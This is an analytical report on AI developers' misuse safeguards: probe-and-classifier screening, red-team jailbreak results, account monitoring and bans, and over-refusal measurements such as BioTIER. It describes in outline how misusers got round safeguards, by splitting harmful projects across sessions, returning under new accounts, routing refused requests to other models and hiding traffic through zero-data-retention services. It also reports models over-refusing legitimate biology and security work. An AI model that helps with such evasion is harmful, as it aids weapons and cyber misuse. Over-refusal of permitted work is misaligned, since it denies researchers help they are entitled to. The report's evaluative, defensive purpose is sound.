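A probe that scores every token could easily raise false alarms, and Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. First, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not stop an answer. Second, they changed which tokens counted most in training. Two conversations may share a harmless opening, with only one of them turning harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, because half the conversations that start that way carry the label "harmful".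 So the team weighted each token's error by

exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is now the averaged score at token t, the sum runs over all the tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. A low score on a harmless opening then costs almost nothing, even if the conversation later turns harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation costs a great deal, which suits a filter that ends the answer at the first alarm.

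On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe beat the small classifier previously used as the screen and almost matched the stronger classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the probe with the stronger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two classifiers. The probe's scores were also less closely correlated with the stronger classifier's than the small classifier's were, which is modest but direct evidence of the partial independence that layered defences need.

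Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can shape a model's output more easily than its internal activity. Tests on old attacks can't settle this, since the attackers weren't trying to fool a probe. New attacks on a system that includes a probe are better evidence.

### The red-teaming behind the January 2026 version

In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier. The system then judges those exchanges by a weighted combination of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. If the probe costs almost nothing to run, screening the million exchanges in the example above would cost about 0.055 × $3,000 = $165 instead of $1,300. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold saving for their real system.

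Researchers compared four designs by paying red-teamers to try to get answers to eight CBRN questions from each. The researchers called a weakness "high-risk" if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Traffic refused |
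|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | None from paid participants; outside experts found some | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | None | 0.050% |

"No universal jailbreak" here means that no single attack obtained answers to all eight questions at the half-detail standard in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts on the final system. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, obtained answers to six or seven of them. Under the 75% cut-off that FAR.AI's leaderboard uses, seven answers would count as universal and six would not, so the headline result may depend on the definition.

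Paid attackers also found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system without a probe, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote. It suggests that results from the paid programme understate what the most skilled attackers can do. This is a reason for caution about the final system, because the finding that it had no universal jailbreak comes from the same kind of programme.

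The numbers of weaknesses are also too small to rank the newer designs. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older pair, 226,000 queries would produce about four high-risk weaknesses on average, but two or fewer about one time in five. The final system's single weakness is even less informative, because at the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 queries would produce one or none almost half the time.

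There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group beat the older one. Together they had eight weaknesses in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. If all the designs were equally strong, a gap that large in favour of the newer ones would appear about one time in twenty. This estimate overstates the evidence because it treats every query as independent, and Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the payments between rounds.

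The evidence on compute use is much firmer. Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs. Compared with the older pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 version added 23.7% to a different model.

The final system flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, or one query in 2,000, between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system, comparing it with the 0.38-point increase in refusals reported in the 2025 paper. But its own rebuild of the older design refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes everything the system flagged, so some of those refusals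 may have been correct. Because it is an average over all users, it is a poor guide to the refusal rate for chemists and biologists, whose ordinary work comes much closer to the forbidden subjects.

### OpenAI's and Google's systems

OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. Fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and some of them use the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. If any classifier flags the conversation, a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety, decides where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

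The main difference is that Anthropic's screen detects signs of harm, while OpenAI's fast classifiers detect a topic. A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, since the screen doesn't have to distinguish a virologist's legitimate question from a sinister one. But it must then send every legitimate conversation about biology to the second stage too. For a general chat service, the share sent on, p, may still be small. For a pharmaceutical company it could approach 100%, and the two-stage design would then save almost nothing.

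For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a separate set of activation classifiers, which it introduced with GPT-5.6. When they detect a pattern that suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the answer for another check. If the check finds nothing harmful, the answer continues. Because a false alarm causes a short wait instead of a refusal, OpenAI can make these classifiers more sensitive.

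The two companies cover the domains differently.

| Domain | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Blocks high-risk answers and some dual-use laboratory help, such as troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment | Rules on CBRN weapons, with human red-teaming |
| Chemistry | Shares the biology system, which also restricts help with scaling up a restricted process | Rules of its own in the 2025 tests; part of the CBRN rules in the 2026 version |
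| Radiological and nuclear | Outside the two areas that the two-stage system covers | Part of the CBRN rules |
| Cyber | Blocks large-scale searches for flaws and the chaining of exploits, except for approved users | Fable 5's classifiers pass cyber work to the weaker Opus 4.8 |

OpenAI's safeguards nominally cover chemical misuse, but most of the published evidence for them concerns biology. The three detailed scenarios that OpenAI uses to test its biological and chemical safeguards each involve a pathogen. Its tables of refusal results cover biology, and so does SecureBio's outside test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) also puts chemistry and biology under one heading. Anthropic's 2025 work is better public evidence on chemistry, since both the synthetic test and the public challenge dealt only with chemical weapons. However, Anthropic has since replaced the model and classifiers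 used in those tests.

Google's safety framework also includes automated screening of prompts and answers, as did the frameworks of all Frontier Model Forum members by July 2025. This alone doesn't show how strong the screening is. FAR.AI's random attacks included universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of Claude Fable 5. Better classifiers or better refusal training could explain the difference.

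For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", so that the two layers are less likely to fail together. This should help, but it doesn't guarantee that both layers are strong. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that, with the classifiers off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. An attacker who got past the classifiers would therefore have met almost no further resistance on this task. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused the requests, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the weakness. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

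## Monitoring of accounts and response to misuse

A classifier decides whether to block a single answer, usually based on one conversation. Developers can also log each account's activity and look for patterns over days or weeks. This monitoring is slower and rarely prevents the first harmful answer. It is meant to find the person behind the requests and cut off their access.

### From a flag to a ban

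OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes the usual steps. Automated systems scan content and behaviour for signs that a user is breaking the rules. Trained staff then read whatever the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier activity. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for deeper investigation or ban the user. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. In biology, OpenAI links this process to its filters, so a blocked answer also triggers an automated review and, if necessary, a human one.

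Human review matters because dangerous users are rare. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, ten of which belong to people planning serious harm, and an automated monitor flags nine of those ten along with 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers receive nine dangerous accounts and about 1,000 harmless ones, or roughly 110 false alarms for each real case. Banning every flagged account would therefore mostly punish honest users. Because reviewers check the flags, the monitor can be more sensitive than a classifier that blocks answers. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time and reduces the user's privacy, but the user still gets an answer.

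In the most serious cases, the developer also informs the authorities. OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. In June 2025 its automated system flagged an account. Staff considered referring it to law enforcement, but the company only banned it. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CP24 (2026) reports that she had got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police named her. OpenAI said it would have referred the account to police under the rules it adopted after the killings. The automated detection had worked, but the threshold for referral was too high and the ban did not keep her out.

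*Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (CybersecAsia, 2026) reports that a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026 found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* (The Decoder) adds that some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high-school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the cases to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. Monitoring found requests that other safeguards had let through, but some users had already received instructions by the time their accounts were suspended.

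### What a record over time reveals

An attacker can divide a harmful project into requests that each look like ordinary work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iranian group that used free Claude accounts to develop malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the group later split the project across smaller sessions. Someone who reads those sessions together is much more likely to recognise the project.

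Even when a classifier blocks harmful requests, an investigation can reveal what no single request could show, such as who else is using the same channel to reach a model. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, as well as every related exchange. Investigators kept looking, partly because the research was due to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

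An account's history can also help investigators judge a user's purpose. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the classifier mostly did not intervene. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and this work could also lead to medicines. One of the researchers, who worked for a national programme, told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. That request would look unremarkable to someone who had not seen the rest of the project.

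Bans also limit how often someone can probe a model for weaknesses. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure carries a 10% chance of a ban. The chance p of succeeding before a ban is then

p = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9 × p

which gives p ≈ 9%. Without bans, a persistent attacker would almost certainly succeed in the end. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 62% (1 − 0.908¹⁰). Bans therefore provide little protection when new accounts are cheap.

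### How banned users return and others stay hidden

Banned users can often get new accounts easily. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform further through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, a Chinese company it accuses of copying Claude's capabilities, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes a repeat offender, an influence operation that was probably Russian.

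Resellers put many customers behind one account, which makes it harder to trace repeated or divided requests to one person. Anthropic found one such account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. Investigators can still use other clues, such as the operator's logins, which in this case came through the same intermediary servers as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

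Misuse through stolen credentials is even harder to address, because it appears to come from the legitimate customer, and banning the account would also cut off that customer. Software connects to a model with a secret code called an API key, and anyone who steals the key can use the model at the owner's expense. Anthropic reports that one political activist ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

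To protect confidential work, some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. A classifier can in principle still screen each message as it passes, but investigators can't read the conversation later. The chikungunya platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide its content, and its users continued to reach Claude through such services after Anthropic's bans.

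Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires retaining some data and checking who users are. The chikungunya case supports this for the most dangerous work, but it is a much weaker reason to keep and inspect everyone's conversations, since stored logs create privacy risks. OpenAI says it limits what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the risk of abuse by staff but still requires users to trust the company.

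### What developers report catching

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out attacks with considerable autonomy, in an espionage campaign that the company attributed to China. Anthropic said its monitoring detected the activity in mid-September, by which time the group had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The company did not publish technical traces that other defenders could search for, so outsiders had little evidence to check.

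In its September 2026 report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic says that attackers of every kind it investigated had adopted this way of working. The table compares three of the report's cyber cases and three of its five biological cases.

| Who, and what they wanted | What first alerted Anthropic | What had already happened | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
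| Russian state-linked group spying on Ukraine and European governments | Not disclosed | Theft of email from at least eight organisations and of more than 300,000 national identity records | Technical traces, and a Microsoft report on some of the same methods |
| Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | Not disclosed | Theft of more than a terabyte of data from one technology company | Technical traces |
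| French-speaking activist attacking European political organisations | Not disclosed | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Technical traces |
| Scientists seeking funds for chikungunya research | The biology classifier | No help with the blocked requests, but later editing help as the research continued | Very little, because Anthropic withheld the institutions and countries |
| Researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | Not disclosed | Weeks of planning and data analysis with Anthropic's weakest models | Very little, for the same reason |
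| Reseller's customer seeking funds for orthopoxvirus research | Not disclosed | A complete application, drafted in about an hour | Very little, for the same reason |

In the cyber cases, Anthropic acted after the attackers had done serious damage. Its bans may have prevented further damage, but nobody can tell how much. The biological cases are harder to interpret because Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. The bird flu case is better evidence that the classifiers work than that monitoring does, because the classifiers blocked this kind of work on stronger models and left the researcher with older ones, which Anthropic thinks gave only limited help.

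A victim or a security firm can use the technical traces to confirm that an intrusion took place, but not to determine how much Claude contributed, because only Anthropic has the conversations. Anthropic's claim that lone attackers now do what once took a skilled team therefore rests largely on its own reading of those conversations.

Apart from one attempt to copy a model's capabilities, none of the reported cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic cites their stricter safeguards as an explanation. But Fable 5 was available for only the last few months of the period, and the reported cases would not include misuse that Anthropic failed to notice.

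OpenAI's recent threat reports contain less about cyber and biology. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers the company's report of 8 October 2026. OpenAI had banned accounts linked to two propaganda campaigns. One campaign had already set up a fake research organisation and recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Outsiders can examine the organisation and its publications, but not the conversations with ChatGPT.

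The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mostly concern scams and influence operations, and none is about biology. Yet by July, journalists had learned that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. A developer's threat reports are therefore a poor guide to how much misuse it knows about, let alone how much occurs.

### How much the monitoring misses

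Developers' figures include only the misuse they detected. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. It chose banned accounts with enough detail to study, so the sample may not represent the other bans, and it can't represent attackers Anthropic never detected.

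A few cases show that monitoring has gaps, but not how large the gaps are. Anthropic first learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from an outside group, All Eyes on Wagner. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account only after a police announcement. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

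Developers could measure part of the miss rate by testing their monitoring the way they test classifiers. Authorised testers would run staged projects through ordinary accounts, credentials that look stolen and resellers, without warning the investigators. The developer would then publish the share of projects the investigators noticed and how long that took. Clymer and colleagues' separate test of bans would cover only part of this. Even the full exercise would give little evidence of how often monitoring misses states with better methods than the testers.

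Companies also have reasons to choose flattering cases, since stories about stopping attackers make them look vigilant. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its September findings, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). But its account is more credible because it also admitted that a banned operator returned within days and that Claude complied with some harmful projects over many sessions.

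A separate objection concerns who decides what counts as misuse. ABC7 San Francisco quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who is uneasy that companies make such judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". The toxin cases show why this matters, because Anthropic banned those researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions and so never had to decide publicly whether their research was acceptable.

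### How companies share what they find

An attacker banned by one company may move to another. The chikungunya platform's developer automated this switch, so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may also use different models at different stages of an operation. Each company then sees only part of the operation. Anthropic shared its findings on the platform with the other affected developers and government authorities.

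In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats from people trying to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards or design tests, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The legal arrangements also protect trade secrets and aim to keep the companies within competition law, which restricts cooperation between rivals.

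The Frontier Model Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gives no examples or totals. So far only the Forum's six member companies take part, and an attacker can move to a developer outside the group or to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The Forum wants to add other developers and explore sharing with governments.

In the same paper, from May 2026, the Forum distinguishes this continuing exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a serious event, and from incident response, which means containing the event and recovering from it. The Forum recommends that companies prepare to respond by naming the responsible staff, writing plans, rehearsing how to escalate a case and establishing contacts with outside experts, and that they build on the teams they already have for other emergencies. It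 also warns governments that a duty to report incidents doesn't create the capacity to deal with them.

Most of this is ordinary good practice, and the Tumbler Ridge case suggests that escalation deserves particular attention. The Forum's advice on reporting is more contentious. It wants reportable incidents to be defined precisely, with input from the companies that must report them, and it wants those companies to have enough time to analyse what happened. It also wants voluntary sharing not to trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would otherwise share less.

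These are reasonable concerns, since vague rules could leave officials with too many trivial reports. But the Forum's members would also benefit from narrow rules, and the Forum would leave near-misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels. If a definition required actual harm, it might exclude all the users who asked ChatGPT about biological weapons. The authorities would then learn about such users only if the company volunteered the information, which OpenAI chose not to do.

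## Legitimate work that gets blocked, and access for verified users

Making a classifier stricter causes more wrongful blocks, especially for people in security and biology, whose ordinary work closely resembles misuse. A penetration tester, paid by a company to break into its own network, takes the same steps as a criminal. The main difference is a contract that the classifier has no access to. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both medical examples to explain why good and bad uses are hard to tell apart.

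### How Anthropic sorts cyber requests

Anthropic has published a list of what the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should and should not block. It sorts requests into four categories, largely by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Creating ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
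| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block everything until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security fixes, analysing logs | Allow everything, apart from mistakes |

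Even the prohibited category contains some legitimate work. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading detection, but it bans requests for help with this because attackers benefit far more than defenders do.

Anthropic's rule on finding software flaws depends on what other models can do. Fable 5 may look for a flaw that many widely available models could find, because its help gives an attacker little and lets a defender fix the flaw. The classifiers should block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. This follows from the idea of uplift, and it lets Anthropic allow more as competitors' models improve. The rule is difficult to apply because the classifier has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

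Anthropic also blocks some requests it believes are probably harmless, a practice its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so the classifiers miss fewer harmful ones. The margin also weakens minor jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the false positives to frustrate users, but preferred that to withholding the model's other abilities.

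Safeguards can also block more legitimate work after release. When Anthropic fixed a reported jailbreak in June 2026, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so users usually get a worse answer rather than none.

Anthropic later relaxed its rules to let Fable 5.1 search for software flaws more freely, though requests for penetration testing and exploit development still go to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, than those on Fable 5 did. Part of this drop comes from the rule change, so the 60% doesn't measure how much better the classifiers have become at recognising harmless requests.

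### What a low error rate means for honest users

Suppose ten in a million conversations are malicious, and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. This rate is realistic for a good system, since Anthropic's classifiers of January 2026 flagged about that share of traffic. The classifier would block about 500 legitimate conversations (999,990 × 0.0005). Even if it also caught all ten malicious ones, they would make up only about 2% of the 510 blocks. For them to make up half, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.001%, fifty times lower.

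The 500 wrongful blocks are also unevenly distributed among users. If 1% of the conversations concern biology or security and all the false alarms occur there, the classifier blocks 500 of about 10,000 such conversations, or 5%. Assuming that the blocks are independent, a researcher who has 20 such conversations a week has a 64% chance of at least one wrongful block that week (1 − 0.95²⁰). A false-alarm rate that almost nobody notices across the whole service can therefore make the model unreliable for a specialist.

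A classifier with a 2% hit rate isn't necessarily too strict. In this example, the developer blocks 50 honest users for every attacker it stops. That is easy to justify if the attacker was making progress towards a biological weapon, but hard to justify if the attacker could get the same help from another model within minutes.

The average also doesn't show how many more honest users are blocked when the classifier is made slightly stricter. Suppose a looser setting would catch nine of the ten attackers and block only 100 honest users. The stricter setting then stops one more attacker but wrongly blocks 400 more honest users. A developer choosing between the two settings should weigh those 400 users against the one attacker, and ignore the average of 50.

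### Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic accepted a very high rate of wrongful blocks in biology when it launched Fable 5. After its tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model instead. Anthropic says that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

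Anthropic replaced the classifier in August 2026. It rewrote the classifier's plain-language rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, the system passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

Patients and students gained most from this change, because Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results, symptoms and textbook biology. Doctors and nurses could also get more help with clinical tasks. But the system still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their research. An 85% reduction across all users could therefore mean almost no improvement for the people whose work the safeguards obstruct most.

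### Independent measurements of over-blocking

A developer can always reduce wrongful blocks by letting more dangerous requests through, so a useful test has to measure both. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, did this with 542 biology prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Most of the team work at SecureBio. They sorted the prompts into three tiers:

- 249 prompts cover the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse to discuss with general users.
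- 149 prompts cover dual-use research, which models should discuss only with verified researchers.
- 144 prompts cover harmless biology, which models should always discuss. Ten of the 24 themes in this tier lie close to dangerous subjects.

The team ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers. Three other AI models judged whether each response contained the requested information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, refusing 96.4% of the prompts in the two restricted tiers, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, the lowest share of any model. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but many of these also answered most of the dangerous ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the restricted prompts.

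Two of the results suggest that developers can improve on the trade-off between refusing restricted prompts and answering harmless ones. The harmless prompts that the strictest models refused were mostly close to the boundary, where a more precise classifier should help. And when Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of restricted prompts, up from 45.5%, and still answered almost as many of the harmless ones. Google had apparently added or tightened a filter outside the model.

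The four strictest models refused many harmless questions but failed to block much of one dangerous subject, which accounted for 42–45% of the restricted prompts they answered. Marshall and colleagues withheld the name of the subject for safety reasons.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* called over-refusal "a minority failure mode" for most generally available models. SecureBio has since begun running the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October. That is far more over-refusal than any model showed in the original study. A week later it answered 56.7%, while its refusals of restricted prompts stayed near 99%. The change came from the filters around the model, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it had continued to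 reduce false positives.

The rise from 37% to 57% is good evidence that many of the earlier blocks added little protection, at least against direct questions. BioTIER doesn't test jailbreaks, so its results don't show whether the narrower filter is easier to get around. Opus 5.5 still refused more than four in ten of the harmless prompts.

SecureBio deliberately included many prompts near the boundary, so the refusal rate of four in ten doesn't carry over to ordinary users' questions. For virologists, the score may understate the problem. Much of their work belongs in the middle tier, where BioTIER counts a refusal as correct because it treats every user as unverified.

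The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a broader measure, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) says the index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreaking methods. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones about the same type of harm. The score combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to refusals.

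The weighting can favour a model that blocks too much. If refusals counted for two-thirds of an ordinary weighted average, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 86, one point more than a model that achieved 85% on both. Buyers should look at the two rates separately.

The Safety Index is also of limited use for judging dual-use work, because its first version concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate purpose. A penetration tester can't yet use the score to predict how often a model will refuse authorised work. Artificial Analysis chose these harms to establish a baseline and plans to add more nuanced cases.

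### Access for verified users

Even a better classifier can't distinguish a penetration tester from a thief when both type the same words. Developers therefore offer trusted access, with looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Suppose verified professionals account for 400 of the 500 wrongful blocks in the earlier example. Exempting them would leave 100 wrongful blocks without loosening the classifier for anyone else. However, one of the ten attackers could also get verified.

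In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, only to a small number of organisations it had chosen for Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Other security professionals could apply for looser safeguards on weaker models. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has also covered newer Mythos models and offered three levels of access.

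| Level | Who can apply | What Anthropic asks for | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity documents, business registration for organisations, and a description of the work | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of real security work, such as an accreditation or certified staff, plus background checks and company-controlled devices | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
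| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also proof of authority to test critical systems, and a review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |

Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every level. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified security team gets no extra help with biology. A firm needs separate approval to use its access on behalf of customers, and those customers may not prompt the model themselves.

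OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it describes as an "identity and trust-based framework" for giving defenders more capable tools. In April 2026 the company planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Under OpenAI's terms, verified users still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

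In August, OpenAI split its Daybreak programme for defenders into two levels of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, while Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of the model. In tests, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, the Blue version 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%.

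The tiny difference between the standard and Blue versions suggests that the model's own training, not the outer filters, caused nearly all of these refusals. A developer that wants to help specialists may have to supply a different version of the model, because switching off the filters does little. Blue may still be useful for routine defence, since the test covered only advanced work.

Access in biology has come more slowly. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. Anthropic was still limiting biologists and chemists to its Opus models in August, when it announced the first participants in a programme it had developed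 with the US government. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now invites life scientists to apply for access to its most capable model.

### Who gets left out

These programmes favour people who work for established organisations. An independent researcher, however skilled, can get Defense Access from Anthropic but not Red Team Access. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide evidence of recent client work. These are reasonable checks that a firm is genuine, but a new two-person firm may struggle to meet them. A scientist can't join OpenAI's biology programme if their institution has no agreement with the company.

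Foreign researchers face further obstacles. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it offered it only to a set of US organisations. Governments can also withdraw access at short notice, as the United States did in June when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A hospital in another country may face the same attackers as an American one and have less money for defence.

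The developers have some good replies. Most defenders need to find and fix flaws, and Defense Access covers much of that work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks. Before it released Mythos 5, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. In September it said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1. OpenAI committed $10 million in usage credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

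These replies are much more convincing for routine cyber defence than for independent research. Someone who discovers a flaw often has to develop an exploit to prove it is serious, and Anthropic reserves exploit development for its higher levels of access. Individual researchers could work through an approved firm, but only if the firm takes an interest in their project. Biology has no widely available intermediate level like Defense Access.

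### Verified accounts as targets

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Attackers already use stolen API keys, and a key with looser safeguards would save them the work of finding a jailbreak.

Anthropic tries to reduce this risk with security requirements. Red Team and Specialized Access require customers to turn off API keys and use phishing-resistant login methods. Defense Access has allowed keys that expire within seven days, but will stop accepting them on 15 December 2026. That change is sensible because seven days is a long time for an automated attack. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into AISI's hardest test network in under a day.

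Stronger logins don't help when the verified user is the attacker. An identity check can confirm that someone works at a laboratory, but not what they intend to do with the model's answers. Such checks might have exposed the scientists who reached Claude through the covert chikungunya platform, but would be much less likely to expose a malicious employee of an approved institution.

The main protection against such insiders is monitoring after approval. Anthropic normally requires verified customers to let it retain their data, and it can withdraw access if it sees misuse. But some customers are exempt and can use the Cyber Verification Program without data retention. Anthropic is also developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring continues but the data stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic says the customer will do any human review by default.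 This protects confidential work, but it can leave the investigation of a suspicious employee to colleagues who may miss the problem or have reasons to hide it.

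## How a reported jailbreak is graded and fixed

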